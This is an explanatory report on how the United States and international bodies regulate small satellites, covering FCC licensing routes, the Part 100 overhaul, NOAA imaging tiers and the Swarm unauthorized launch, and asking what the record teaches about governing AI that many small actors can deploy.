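# What the Regulation of Small Satellites Shows About Governing AI That Many Small Actors Can Deploy

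## What are small satellites, who regulates them, and why compare them with AI?

A small satellite, or smallsat, is a spacecraft light and cheap enough for a university, a start-up or a young national space agency to build. Until about 2000 most satellites belonged to governments and large telecommunications companies, and regulators wrote the rules on licensing, radio frequencies and debris with those owners in mind. Cheap standard designs have since let hundreds of other organisations reach orbit under much the same rules. Their record is relevant to a current problem in governing artificial intelligence (AI), which is that many people and small firms can run or alter systems they could not have developed themselves.

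No law defines how small a small satellite must be. In its *Guidance on Space Object Registration and Frequency Management* (2015), the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) sorted satellites into mass classes, from "mini" (below 1,000 kg) down to "femto" (below 100 g), but noted that no definition was generally accepted. Chin, Coelho and colleagues (2017) set the limit at 300 kg in *CubeSat 101*, a NASA handbook for first-time builders, while the consultancy BryceTech sets it at 1,200 kg. Any count of small satellites therefore needs to include the mass limit used. The international obligations that UNOOSA described are the same for a 1 kg student project as for a television satellite of several tonnes.

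"Cubesat" is a narrower term with an exact definition. The basic unit, 1U, is a cube 10 cm on a side. *CubeSat Design Specification* (Johnstone, 2022) sets the usual maximum at 2 kg for 1U, and larger cubesats combine units up to 12U and 24 kg. Professors Jordi Puig-Suari of California Polytechnic State University and Bob Twiggs of Stanford began the CubeSat project in 1999 to give university scientists affordable access to space.

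### How reaching orbit became cheap

The standard cut costs on the ground first. Because every cubesat has the same shape, companies can mass-produce frames, circuit boards and solar panels and sell them off the shelf, so a new team no longer has to design each part itself. Chin and colleagues credited this with opening satellite building to smaller universities and even schools.

It also solved a problem for launch companies, which have good reason to refuse an unknown student satellite because a loose part or a burst battery could wreck the main cargo. Cubesats travel in a dispenser, a sturdy box with a spring and a door. Builders slide their cubesats into the box, and technicians bolt it to the rocket wherever there is room. In space, an electrical signal opens the door and the spring pushes the satellites out. The launch company has to trust only the box and a short list of rules about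 what goes inside it. The rules require a cubesat to stay switched off until it leaves the dispenser and to have at least three independent safeguards against accidental radio transmission.

These rules are guidelines, and the launch company's own requirements override them. Builders follow them anyway because, as Johnstone explained, each departure from the specification lowers the chance of finding a launch. Much of the technical discipline among small operators thus came from wanting to get their satellites launched, without a regulator's involvement.

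At first, cubesats travelled in leftover space on rockets launched for other missions. NASA still runs a scheme like this, paying to launch selected cubesats in return for a report on the results. Other cubesats travel to the International Space Station as cargo and are released from there. In 2014 a cosmonaut on a spacewalk threw the Peruvian cubesat Chasqui 1 into orbit by hand, which Chin and colleagues described as extremely uncommon.

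Rideshare launches, which carry satellites from many operators on one rocket, changed the scale of small-satellite launches. SpaceX, the American company that builds the reusable Falcon 9, made them a regular service. Its *Smallsat Rideshare Program* page lists a price of $350,000 for 50 kg to a Sun-synchronous orbit and $7,000 for each further kilogram, with a flight about every four months. (A Sun-synchronous orbit passes over each place at the same local time every day, which suits cameras.) At the per-kilogram rate, launching a 1U cubesat at its 2 kg limit would cost $14,000, but the smallest purchase from SpaceX is 50 kg. Firms known as integrators therefore reserve space on the rocket, gather satellites from many customers and fit them into dispensers.

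Small operators now reach orbit through a few such firms. The German integrator Exolaunch handled 49 of the 81 satellites on a July 2026 flight, for 20 international customers, according to Spaceflight Now's *Fire detectors, military tech demos, 3D printers among SpaceX rideshare payloads* (2026). Boyle (2026) reported in *SpaceX's rideshare launch kicks off milestone mission for Starfish Space's first Otter* that a single Falcon 9 carried 130 payloads on 1 October.

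Cheap access to orbit may not last. SpaceX has stopped taking rideshare reservations for flights after late 2028 or early 2029, according to *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9* (Foust, 2026). Executives at a Paris industry conference in September 2026 said privately that they could no longer buy a Falcon 9 for any commercial mission. SpaceX has made no formal announcement, but it plans to move its business to Starship, a much larger rocket that is probably too big for this market. Integrators are buying whole rockets to run their own rideshare flights. Evan Hoyt, president of the integrator SEOPS, expects customers to pay more than they paid SpaceX, according to Payload's *SEOPS Doubles Down on Waymaker Dedicated Rideshare Program*. Hoyt was describing his own firm's prices and has an interest in preparing customers for them. Still, the low prices of the past few years plainly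 owed much to SpaceX's willingness to sell space on its rocket.

### Two populations in one count

Cubesats are numerous but are no longer the typical satellite. *Satellite statistics*, by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell on Jonathan's Space Pages, counts 3,046 cubesats launched by the start of 2026. Of these, 1,863 have fallen back into the atmosphere, and McDowell lists about 870 as possibly still active. A record 390 were launched in 2025, about one in twelve of the 4,526 payloads of every kind that Jonathan's Space Pages records for that year. A separate database, nanosats.eu's *Total nanosatellites and CubeSats launched* (2026), lists 3,165 by 31 July 2026, including launch failures.

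The figure for smallsats is far larger, but most of them belong to a few broadband constellations, which are fleets of hundreds or thousands of satellites that provide internet access. BryceTech's *Smallsats by the Numbers 2026* (2026), which sets the limit at 1,200 kg, counted 4,466 smallsats launched in 2025, or 98% of all spacecraft launched that year. Of these, 3,511 belonged to five constellations: SpaceX's Starlink, OneWeb, Amazon's LEO network, and the Chinese systems Qianfan and Guowang. A Starlink satellite is "small" only under a generous limit, and SpaceX is among the most powerful companies in the industry, with plenty of lawyers.

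The other 955 smallsats are the relevant ones for a study of low-resource actors. BryceTech counted 305 smallsat operators in 2025, up from 222 in 2024 and 65 in 2016, and found that 133 were launching their first smallsat. Excluding the constellations, that is about three satellites per operator. Roughly a third of the 955 weighed 10 kg or less, and fewer than a third weighed more than 200 kg.

Even this group is uneven, since it includes military and intelligence fleets such as that of the US National Reconnaissance Office. It also includes many operators with only a few satellites. About 180 academic institutions launched smallsats between 2016 and 2025, and the most prolific of them has 11 active ones. The governments of 29 countries, including Kenya, Senegal, Peru and Zimbabwe, have between one and five each. SpaceX owns 9,380 of the 11,754 active smallsats launched in those ten years,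 while more than 300 smaller companies together own about a tenth of the total.

The two groups strain a regulator in different ways. A constellation has one applicant with thousands of satellites, and an agency can negotiate with that applicant for years. The diffuse group includes hundreds of applicants, many of whom are dealing with a space agency for the first time and may never do so again. Starlink's behavior is a poor guide to a university's, and statistics covering all smallsats mostly describe Starlink.

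Both groups do depend largely on American launch companies, which carried 89% of the smallsats launched in 2025, even though operators come from more than 80 countries. Small rockets built for small payloads carried only 4%.

### The chain of responsibility

International law reaches private satellite operators through their governments. This rests on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, written when states did nearly everything in space. Article VI, as reproduced by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by "the appropriate State Party". When a university launches a cubesat, the treaty's duties therefore fall on its government rather than on the university, and the government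 must pass them on through national law.

Article VII also gives states a financial motive to regulate satellites. A state is liable for damage by a space object if it launched the object, paid for the launch, or provided the territory or facility. Several governments can therefore be liable for damage by one student satellite.

The treaty does not define "the appropriate State", which is a problem when a company has its offices in one country, its owners in another and its launch in a third. It also does not prescribe how a state should authorise and supervise, so each country writes its own conditions and picks its own agency, which, as UNOOSA noted, may be a radio regulator, a space agency or a science ministry.

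In the United States, three agencies regulate small satellites, and none oversees the whole mission. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radio transmissions of private satellites. Nearly every private operator needs its approval because a satellite without a radio is of little use. The FCC now also examines debris plans. In July 2026 it replaced much of its satellite rulebook and ended its separate licensing route for small satellites, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 3)* (2026).

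The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has handled licences for private satellites that observe the Earth. It mainly considers what the cameras and other sensors can see and who may receive the pictures. A cubesat with no such sensor does not need this licence.

The FAA licenses commercial launches and re-entries. The licence goes to the rocket company, but during its review the FAA also checks that the satellites on board have the other approvals they need.

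Two international bodies are also involved, and neither deals directly with operators. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, keeps the master register of radio frequencies. A national government sends it a notice, called a filing, of the frequencies a satellite will use, so that other governments can object to or plan around them. UNOOSA maintains the UN register of space objects on behalf of the Secretary-General. After launch, one state enters the satellite in its national register and reports it to the UN. The report must come through a diplomatic mission, and UNOOSA treats reports sent directly by companies, universities or individuals as invalid.

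A cubesat team at an American university applies to the FCC, which also sends the ITU filing, and to NOAA if the satellite carries a camera. The launch company deals with the FAA, and the State Department registers the satellite with the UN after launch. Licensing, filing and registration are separate steps, done by different people at different times, and a satellite can have one without the others.

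In 2015 UNOOSA remarked that small missions often fell short of the rules, very often because their operators were inexperienced or did not know the regulations. It gave no figures, so the remark probably reflects the office's experience of receiving the paperwork. Still, it suggests that operators failed to follow the rules more often out of ignorance than defiance, and the two call for different remedies.

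### Interference and collision debris

Most of these rules exist to prevent two kinds of harm, and both spread well beyond the operator who causes them.

The first is radio interference. Satellites share a limited range of usable frequencies with one another and with services on the ground. Almost all small satellites fly in low Earth orbit, the region below about 2,000 km, where a satellite circles the planet roughly every hour and a half. One that transmits on the wrong frequency can disturb reception in one country after another, and engineers cannot reach it to switch it off. The ITU's rules therefore require anyone flying an amateur-radio satellite to set up a ground station that can stop its transmissions at once. This safeguard fails if the satellite can no longer receive commands, as when a cheap satellite's receiver breaks.

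The second harm is debris. Objects in low orbit travel at more than seven kilometres per second, so even a small fragment can disable a working satellite, and a collision between two large objects creates thousands of new fragments. In 2009 the American communications satellite Iridium 33 struck the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251. Wreckage from both was still passing close to satellites in 2025, according to the European Space Agency's yearly survey of Earth's orbits (ESA, 2026). Other break-ups, such as explosions in propulsion systems, have so far produced more fragments than collisions have.

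Thin air slows objects in the lowest orbits and brings them down within a few years, while debris much higher up can remain for centuries. Regulators therefore limit how long a dead satellite may stay in orbit.

Few small satellites can steer, which makes collisions harder to avoid. Of 3,417 nanosatellites (roughly, satellites of up to 10 kg) that nanosats.eu counted by July 2026, 279 had propulsion. The rest cannot readily move out of the way, so when one is on course to pass too close to a working satellite, the other satellite's operator has to burn fuel to avoid it or accept the risk.

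This is why a single careless operator can harm everyone. The owner of a dead cubesat loses only the cubesat, perhaps after its experiment has already finished. The owners of every other satellite at that altitude bear the remaining risk, and they have no contract with the careless operator and often no court in common. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Prices alone will not correct it, and cheaper access to space makes it worse, because missions cost less but can do just as much damage to others. The harm crosses borders, but the power to prevent it is largely national. ESA described debris as a global problem that can be solved only with global support, but noted that individual nations, operators and manufacturers have to carry out the measures.

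### Diffuse AI deployment and the uses of a comparison

Diffuse AI deployment means many actors with modest resources running, modifying or building AI systems. Examples include a hobbyist who runs a model on a home computer, a start-up that trains an existing model further on its own data, and a university group that builds a small model from scratch. Much of it relies on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, then run and change outside the developer's control. The term also covers small firms that build products on a large developer's model over the internet, although the developer can still refuse them service. It does not cover the training of the largest models by a few wealthy companies, much as the diffuse group of satellite operators does not include Starlink.

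Small satellites and AI are worth comparing because they pose similar regulatory problems. In each field, a technology that once needed a large organisation came within reach of small ones, many of them unfamiliar with the rules, and some of the possible harm falls on strangers. The satellite field has some twenty years of experience with this. The evidence is also unusually good, because radars and telescopes on the ground track objects in orbit whether or not their owners report them, so regulators can compare what operators promised with what their satellites did.

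The record of small-satellite regulation can show whether a simplified licence, a public register or a check by the launch company worked for small actors, and often why. It can also show unplanned side effects and the conditions each mechanism depended on. For example, checks before launch may have worked because every satellite needs a place on one of a few rockets. If so, we would need evidence about AI to know whether its deployment also depends on something that only a few suppliers provide.

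The comparison cannot show how often a rule would succeed in AI or how much harm it would prevent. Spaceflight is a single case with its own history and physics, and interference and debris from satellites are a poor guide to the size or kind of damage AI could do. Resemblance between the two fields is also weak evidence, because supporters and opponents of strict AI licensing can each pick the similarities or differences that suit them without learning anything about whether licensing works.

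Failures also carry over to AI more readily than successes. Satellite regulators have several advantages: a widely ratified treaty that makes states answerable for their operators' activities in space, physical objects that others can see, and a launch that nearly every operator must buy from someone else. If a rule failed with small operators despite these advantages, it is suspect in any field that lacks them. A rule that succeeded may have done so because of them, and would need separate evidence before anyone relied on it for AI.

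## How did the United States license many small satellite operators?

Until 2020, a small American operator could apply for the FCC's permission to transmit under three parts of the agency's rules: part 97 for amateur radio, part 5 for experiments, and part 25 for commercial and other regular services. The FCC had not written any of them with small companies in mind. In 2019 it adopted another route for such companies, and in July 2026 it voted to abolish that route.

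### The routes before 2020

The amateur route is the cheapest. Amateur radio is a hobby service with its own reserved frequencies. Under part 97, a licensed amateur takes responsibility for the satellite's radio and notifies the FCC before launch, without applying for a separate satellite licence. The operator may not use the frequencies to make money, so this route suits a student cubesat whose signals anyone may receive, but not a start-up that sells data.

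Part 5 covers experiments, technical demonstrations and product trials. A licence normally runs for two years, or up to five if the applicant can justify it. The holder generally cannot sell a service except in an FCC-approved market trial. It must also avoid interfering with other users of its frequencies and accept any interference from them. The FCC's *Streamlining Licensing Procedures for Small Satellites*, a draft of the 2019 order, notes that university researchers sometimes want more protection from interference.

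That left part 25, under which a company could sell services and claim protection from interference. The FCC divided part 25 satellites only by whether they were geostationary, meaning that they stay above one point on the equator. A single cubesat on a two-year mission therefore went through the same process and paid the same fee as a constellation of hundreds. The fee was $471,575 in 2020, according to the legal news site JD Supra. That is more than SpaceX now charges to launch 50 kg. The FCC acknowledged that fees could exceed the total cost of a small mission.

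Part 25 also put applicants through processing rounds. When a company applied for frequencies that other non-geostationary systems might want, the FCC set a cut-off date and considered the competing applications together. Companies in the same round generally shared the frequencies on equal terms and had priority over later arrivals. According to Greenberg Traurig, a company that missed the cut-off often waited for the next round before the FCC examined the substance of its application. Priority is valuable to a constellation meant to operate for decades, but the operator of a cubesat that will burn up in three years gains little from it and may not be able to wait.

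Licensees also had to post a surety bond, a guarantee from an insurer or bank to pay the government if the company does not deploy its satellites. Bonds discourage companies from claiming frequencies for satellites they may never build, but a start-up has to pay for its bond before it has any revenue.

The high fees for a part 25 licence gave small companies a reason to apply for experimental licences for commercial systems, which made the boundary between the two kinds of licence harder to enforce. ORBCOMM, an established satellite operator, complained to the FCC that a growing number of applicants were doing this improperly. ORBCOMM had an interest in keeping cheaper rivals out, but the FCC agreed that the difference in fees could encourage such applications.

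### The 2019 streamlined process

The FCC proposed a new licensing route within part 25 in April 2018, and nearly everyone who commented supported it. The agency adopted the order on 1 August 2019, and the White House budget office approved the related paperwork the following February (FCC, 2020). The rules took effect on 19 August 2020, 28 months after the proposal.

The new process cut the application fee to $30,000, about a sixteenth of the old fee. Applicants skipped the processing rounds and had an extra year to post a bond, so a company with a nearly finished satellite had time to launch before posting one. The process was optional, and the amateur and experimental routes stayed open. Universities could use the new process too, but $30,000 is about twice the price of launching a 1U cubesat at SpaceX's per-kilogram rate. A law clinic asked the FCC to make the process more usable for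 universities and non-profit groups.

An application could cover at most ten satellites, and the applicant had to certify that each met fourteen criteria. *Applications for streamlined small space station authorization*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists them all. To see how the criteria worked, suppose a start-up wants to fly one 3U cubesat that collects readings from soil sensors on farms. The satellite measures about 10 by 10 by 34 cm, weighs 4 kg and has no propulsion. A rideshare rocket will release it at 500 km, and the engineers expect air drag to bring it down four years later.

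**Size and number.** Each satellite could weigh no more than 180 kg, including propellant, and had to measure at least 10 cm on its shortest side. A cubesat is far below the weight limit but only just meets the minimum size. The minimum helps ground stations track the satellite, and the FCC had already refused an application from the start-up Swarm because its satellites were thinner. Each licence covered at most ten satellites, but SpaceNews reported in 2020 that a company with more could seek several authorisations.

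The satellite had to fly in a non-geostationary orbit and spend no more than six years in space, including its descent. It also had to be released at 600 km or below, unless it had propulsion to avoid collisions and leave orbit. The start-up's cubesat meets all three conditions. If the rocket had released it at 590 km, it would still have met the altitude limit, but the air there is so thin that its descent would probably have taken well over six years. Rideshare customers must choose among the orbits on offer, so whether a small company qualified could depend on which flights had room.

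**Collision and re-entry.** Three criteria set limits on calculated risks:

- The chance of hitting an object of 10 cm or larger during the satellite's time in orbit could be no more than 1 in 1,000.
- The chance that small debris or a meteoroid would disable the satellite and prevent its disposal could be no more than 1 in 100.
- The calculated chance that surviving pieces would injure someone on the ground had to be zero.

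The cubesat should pass all three. It is a small target, drag will bring it down even if it stops working, and almost all of it should burn up. But a heavy tungsten or titanium part might survive re-entry and make the satellite ineligible.

In orbit, the operator could not release debris, such as a discarded lens cover, and had to limit the risk of an accidental explosion, for example from a battery. The satellite's signal had to carry a unique marker, which helps distinguish it when one rocket releases a hundred similar objects. The operator also had to respond to collision warnings. An operator whose satellite has no propulsion can contact the other satellite's operator, share its orbital data and perhaps turn its satellite to change the drag.

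**Radio.** The operator had to be able to switch off the transmitter from the ground. It also had to certify that its signals would be compatible with existing users and would not "materially constrain" later ones. This was the criterion most open to judgement, and the applicant had to explain in writing how others could share the frequencies. Sharing is easy when a satellite communicates with a single ground station, but harder when it receives signals from thousands of sensors across a continent, because it then uses its frequencies over a much wider area.

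Even with these certifications, applicants still had to submit the standard technical forms and written statements on subjects such as public benefit, tracking and any approach to crewed spacecraft. But the fee was now proportionate to the mission. At SpaceX's per-kilogram rate, launching this cubesat would cost $28,000, slightly less than the streamlined application fee. The old fee would have been nearly seventeen times the launch cost.

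Whether the process succeeded depends on how many operators used it and how quickly the FCC approved them, but the FCC cited neither figure when it gave its reasons for abolishing the process. Gregory Coutros, an FCC attorney, said the agency received 295 applications for satellite licences in 2024, far more than about a decade earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast. That total covers satellites of every size, so it is weak evidence about small operators.

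The most specific criticism came from Spire, a company that sells weather and shipping data from its own small satellites. Spire told the FCC that changes in launch availability and solar activity had led several licensees to plan very short missions in order to stay within the six-year limit. (An active Sun heats and expands the upper atmosphere, so satellites come down sooner than when the Sun is quiet.) Operators also had no right to replace satellites under the same licence. Spire wanted looser limits for itself, but the problem it described follows directly from the criteria, because whether a satellite met the six-year limit depended partly on solar activity, which a company cannot control, and on launch dates, over which it has little control.

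### Part 100 and the end of the small-satellite route

The order that abolished the streamlined process covers far more than small satellites. Under the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), a new part 100 will replace all of part 25. In its announcement, the FCC (2026) promised a "licensing assembly line" and reported that all three commissioners had voted in favour. Coutros had argued in January that part 25 was written when there were fewer applications, and that the FCC could no longer examine each one individually. Forrester (2026), in *FCC*, reported that the agency hopes to cut review times from years to months or even weeks.

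The new system relies on certifications that the applicant signs under penalty of perjury. The soil-sensor start-up would file a main form about the company and its owners, a schedule describing the orbit, another describing the frequencies, a short description of the system, and a brief statement of how the public would benefit. On most technical points, it would certify that the satellite meets a published criterion. If it could not certify compliance with a rule, it would have to request a waiver and explain why the FCC should grant one. For some criteria that are not rules, it could submit additional information instead.

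The FCC then has 30 days to publish the application for comment or tell the applicant what is missing. The comment period normally lasts 15 days. If the agency has not acted within 60 days after that, it must tell the applicant why. A complete application can therefore wait about three and a half months before the FCC has to either decide or explain the delay.

An application that complies with the rules benefits from a presumption that approving it is in the public interest, which the FCC calls a "default to yes". The presumption does not cover everything. The agency will look more closely at seven kinds of case:

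- a certification the applicant could not make;
- a request for a waiver;
- a foreign-licensed satellite seeking to serve the US market;
- foreign ownership;
- participation in a processing round;
- limits on the available frequencies;
- frequencies that require coordination with federal agencies.

Processing rounds become voluntary and will open every year, at first for four groups of high frequencies that suit broadband constellations. A company that joins a round gains priority over later entrants, but must post a $10 million bond that shrinks as it deploys its satellites. Other companies post no bond and have looser deployment deadlines, but must operate compatibly with existing and future systems.

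The FCC argued for abolishing the small-satellite route because small operators would receive "essentially the same or similar benefits" under the general rules, since they could stay out of processing rounds and would need no bond. More operators would also qualify, because the limits of 180 kg and ten satellites per licence would disappear. The communications company Kepler had proposed changes to the small-satellite rules, but the agency did not consider them because it was removing the rules.

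### Who gains and who loses

The new rules most clearly help companies that had outgrown the old limits. An operator with twelve satellites no longer has to divide them between licences, and a 200 kg satellite can get the same treatment as a 4 kg one. Most systems will get a 20-year licence by default, although applicants can ask for a shorter one. Holders of streamlined small-satellite licences will generally be released from their bonds once part 100 takes effect. In the view of the law firm DLA Piper (2026), ending most bonds lowers the cost of entering the industry.

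Conditional approvals should also help small companies that have booked a launch. For example, if the FCC is waiting for another agency to agree to the use of a shared frequency, it can approve the rest of the application and leave that question open. A company with a place on a rideshare flight has little influence over the launch date, so conditional approval may matter more to it than to an operator that buys whole rockets.

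Small operators with unusual plans may gain less. DLA Piper warned that the many categories for closer review could delay novel requests indefinitely. Two of those categories are likely to affect start-ups in particular, because some will have foreign investors and some will want frequencies that they must share with federal agencies. The 2019 criteria did not remove these obstacles either. Because of them, a small, low-risk satellite will not always get a quick review.

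The most definite concern is annual fees, which are separate from the application fee. Operators with streamlined licences have historically paid less than a twentieth of what other non-geostationary systems pay each year, according to Cooley's *FCC Adopts Rules Overhauling Space Station Licensing Rules* (2026), a law firm's summary of the order. This discount depends on rules the FCC is abolishing, because when the FCC (2024) adopted a new method of calculating annual fees for small satellites, it identified them as those licensed under the two streamlined sections. The FCC revised its methods for space stations again in *Assessment and Collection of Space and Earth Station Regulatory Fees* (2025). The 2026 order leaves annual fees to a separate proceeding, so operators do not know whether the discount will survive. During the consultation, Spire pointed to the value of the lower fee but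 accepted that the issue was outside the order's scope.

Under Part 100, the FCC will also rely more on the applicant's word before approval and more on penalties afterwards, so it is likely to discover mistakes later. Verizon, the telecommunications company, warned that this could let more errors through. The FCC replied that applicants must still submit much of the same technical information, that the public can examine it, and that an operator can lose its licence for a false certification. An applicant with a history of breaking the rules will also lose the presumption of approval.

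These answers deal better with deliberate cheating than with honest error. Small missions often break rules through inexperience, as UNOOSA remarked, and an inexperienced applicant may certify something untrue in good faith. The FCC pointed out that operators may be unable to correct a violation once a satellite is in orbit. But it rejected a suggestion from two commenters, Howard and Stilwell, that officials periodically or randomly check certifications after approval, because it thought the checks would burden both licensees and staff. It also declined to create separate tiers of violation for good-faith and wilful mistakes, though it kept discretion over most penalties. Random checks before launch would have been a modest safeguard for first-time operators, and the order contains no obvious substitute.

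In the order, the FCC told its Space Bureau, which licenses satellites, to announce later when part 100 would take effect. The streamlined section was still in the federal code on 14 August 2026. Until part 100 takes effect, the bureau decides applications under the old rules. After that, it will try to apply the new review process to pending applications and may let applicants supply missing information.

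The amateur and experimental routes remain. In the same document, the FCC proposed a dedicated experimental licence for space projects, because applicants are often unsure whether to apply under part 5 or part 25. The licence would last two years, or up to five with good reason, and would not protect operators from interference. If the FCC adopts it, many small operators will again have a separate route that suits them, though they will qualify by testing something rather than by being small.

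### NOAA's tiers

NOAA's 2020 rule for imaging satellites, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*, sorts systems into three tiers by whether anyone else already sells similar images, regardless of the size of the satellite or the company. Tier 1 systems produce images that match those available from sources outside NOAA's control, such as foreign companies, and face the fewest conditions. Tier 2 systems produce images matched only by those of other American licensees. Their operators must also obey government orders to limit imaging temporarily, for instance during a conflict. Tier 3 systems produce images that nobody else offers, and the government may attach further temporary conditions to their licences.

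A student cubesat with an ordinary camera would normally belong to tier 1, because better pictures are already on sale. A large commercial satellite could also be in tier 1, and a tiny one with an unprecedented sensor could be in tier 3. The reasoning is that restricting an American company achieves little if a customer can buy the same image abroad.

The FCC and NOAA were dealing with different harms, so neither scheme would have worked for the other agency. A satellite is no less likely to collide because a foreign company flies a similar one. Still, the comparison helps explain why the FCC's limits became outdated. The FCC based its criteria on a typical small satellite from around 2019, but companies went on to build heavier satellites and larger fleets. NOAA's categories can change without a new rule because they depend on what the market offers at the time. Anyone designing licence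 tiers for AI would face the same choice between fixed thresholds and a test that changes with the market.

### Did the separate tier fail?

The FCC appears to have extended its small-satellite approach to larger operators. Under the 2019 process, applicants who certified that they met published limits could skip the processing rounds and postpone the bond. Part 100 offers most applicants similar terms and removes the bond entirely. It also keeps the requirement to share frequencies without materially constraining others. The FCC would probably not have kept so much of the 2019 process if it thought the process had gone badly.

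Despite the resemblance, Part 100 might have looked much the same without the 2019 process. When the FCC explained why it was ending that process, it did not cite the experience of small operators as a model. It was also responding to more applications and to pressure from companies with big constellations, which stood to benefit most from faster approvals.

There is a stronger case that the tier was too narrow. Its six-year limit excluded low-risk satellites that took slightly longer to descend, and its cap on the number of satellites forced growing companies to file several applications. The FCC could have fixed both faults by raising the thresholds. By abolishing the category instead, it also removed the basis for the lower annual fee. The agency can offer quick approval to everyone, and doing so reduces its work, but a discount for small operators requires some definition of who is small.

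## What happened when an operator launched after being refused?

Penalties after launch will matter more under part 100, and the FCC has already used them against a company that knowingly broke the rules. In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a Silicon Valley start-up, put four small satellites into orbit a month after the agency had refused permission. As far as anyone could remember, no American company had launched a commercial satellite without regulators' approval before, according to Nextgov's *Launching Rogue Satellites Into Space Was a ‘Mistake’* (2018).

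### The refusal

Sara Spangelo, an engineer who had worked at Google and at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, co-founded Swarm to build a network of at least 100 tiny satellites. They would carry short messages from cheap devices on the ground, such as sensors in farm fields. In April 2017 the company applied to the FCC for an experimental licence to test the idea with four prototypes called SpaceBEEs, which it said would launch on India's Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV).

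Each SpaceBEE was 10 cm square and 2.8 cm thick. Together, the four filled the space of an ordinary 1U cubesat and weighed 1.27 kg, so the difficulty was in tracking them, not launching them. The US military's Space Surveillance Network tracks objects in orbit with radar, and satellite operators use its data to see whether a collision is likely. The FCC considered detection routine only for objects at least 10 cm across in every direction.

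Swarm proposed two ways to make its satellites easier to track. Each satellite would report its own position from a GPS receiver, and reflectors on its thin sides would return a stronger radar echo. But a satellite that has failed cannot report its position, and the reflectors worked in a radio band that none of the network's tracking radars used, according to The Space Review's *Unlicensed swarms in space* (2018).

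Anthony Serafini, head of the FCC's experimental licensing branch, rejected the application on 12 December 2017. According to SpaceNews, he wrote that if a SpaceBEE came close to a working satellite, that satellite's operator would be less able to judge the danger and plan a manoeuvre.

The satellites later proved easier to follow than the FCC had feared. In *Exhibit A*, a June 2018 filing, Swarm Technologies told the FCC that the military network had tracked all four without gaps. Swarm had an interest in saying so, but IEEE Spectrum's *Swarm Asks FCC for Permission to Have Its Rogue Satellites Phone Home* reported that the military catalogue held live entries for all four. LeoLabs, a company that sells tracking data, also had no trouble finding them. The FCC was probably too pessimistic about these satellites, which ended up at about 500 km. But it could not have known that in advance,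 and nobody could have brought the satellites back if its fears had been correct.

### The launch

Swarm had hoped to fly in September 2017, but a PSLV failure that August delayed the flight into the new year. On 8 January 2018 the company applied again for a licence, this time for larger satellites that met the 10 cm minimum. They were to fly in April with Rocket Lab, which launches small rockets from New Zealand. On 12 January the PSLV lifted off with the four SpaceBEEs on board. The SpaceBEEs exchanged signals with ground stations in Georgia for more than a week, according to *FCC Reaches $900,000 Settlement in Unauthorized Satellite Launch Case* (2019), a report by ARRL, the American amateur radio association.

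When a reporter asked Spangelo why Swarm had not stopped the launch, she said that other companies had received approval after launching, so "we were still hopeful at that point". An FCC spokesman said he would try to verify her claim about other companies but had not answered by the time the interview appeared.

Some evidence suggests that approvals often came very late. ThePrint's *How ISRO ended up launching 4 US satellites without safety approvals* quotes Jenny Barna of Spire, the weather-data company, as saying that some of its satellites were already on the launch pad when the FCC approved them "at the last second". But Spire's applications were still pending, whereas the FCC had refused Swarm's in writing. A lawyer for the consultant who handled Swarm's applications told the news site Quartz that the consultant had made the refusal clear to Spangelo.

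Swarm therefore did not break the rules through inexperience. Schedule pressure is a more likely explanation. The refusal arrived about a month before launch, roughly when the company was due to deliver its satellites. Withdrawing would have meant waiting for another flight.

### How the FCC found out

Amateur satellite trackers noticed first. The Indian Space Research Organisation's (ISRO) brochure for the flight listed four SpaceBEEs, with a pixelated picture, and gave their owner only as "USA". Gunter Krebs, a German software engineer who runs a website about satellites, recognised them from Swarm's regulatory filings and emailed the company, but got no reply. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell also guessed that they were Swarm's.

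The FCC granted Swarm's second application in February without knowing that the company already had four unlicensed satellites in orbit. On 7 March, 54 days after the launch, it set that grant aside by email. In the email, which is public as *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside* (Serafini, 2018), the FCC said it needed to assess whether the "apparent unauthorized launch" affected Swarm's fitness to hold a licence. IEEE Spectrum published the story two days later.

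It is unclear what first alerted the FCC to the launch. According to the order that closed the case, Swarm admitted it only after the FCC had discovered it. For almost eight weeks, the FCC had its own refusal on file, knew which rocket Swarm had planned to use, and could have read the brochure listing the satellites on that rocket, but apparently nobody there compared the refusal with the brochure.

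### Why no check stopped the launch

Spaceflight Industries, the Seattle broker that had arranged Swarm's place on the rocket, was the organisation best placed to stop it. Its president, Curt Blake, said the company always told customers that getting licences was their responsibility. He told SpaceNews in March 2018 that he had "always assumed that people wouldn't launch something if they couldn't" get approval, and called this "a self-regulation function". In June he told an industry conference that Swarm had misrepresented its regulatory status to Spaceflight.

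Blake had a reason to shift the blame, but a person familiar with the launch also told Quartz that Spaceflight did not know the FCC had raised any concerns. Even if Swarm misled its broker, Spaceflight seems to have relied on the customer's word. A hobbyist in Germany had seen Swarm's application in public files, so a broker could have looked for a licence before loading the satellites.

Spaceflight and the launch company also had little reason to check, because the dispenser already protected the rocket and the main cargo. Swarm's satellites endangered other people's satellites, months or years after the launch company had finished its work. Commercial self-interest leads builders to follow the cubesat standard, but it gave nobody on this launch a strong reason to ask about collisions in orbit.

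Antrix, ISRO's commercial arm, sold the launch. According to The Hindu, its contract placed the same duty on the customer, and Antrix described the missing licence as an internal matter for the United States. That position was uncomfortable for India, which could have been liable under the Outer Space Treaty for damage by the SpaceBEEs because they launched from its territory. Neither Antrix nor ISRO explained what checks, if any, it had made on the satellites' paperwork.

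In the United States, the FAA does check whether satellites have their other approvals, but it did not have to approve this flight. The check is part of a payload review, which the FAA carries out when a company applies for a launch licence. The review also considers whether the payload would endanger public safety or property, harm national security or foreign policy, or put the country in breach of its international obligations. The FAA leaves radio and imaging questions to the FCC and NOAA, and it does not rule on satellites that the US government owns. For an ordinary commercial cubesat, much of the review is therefore confirming that another agency has approved it.

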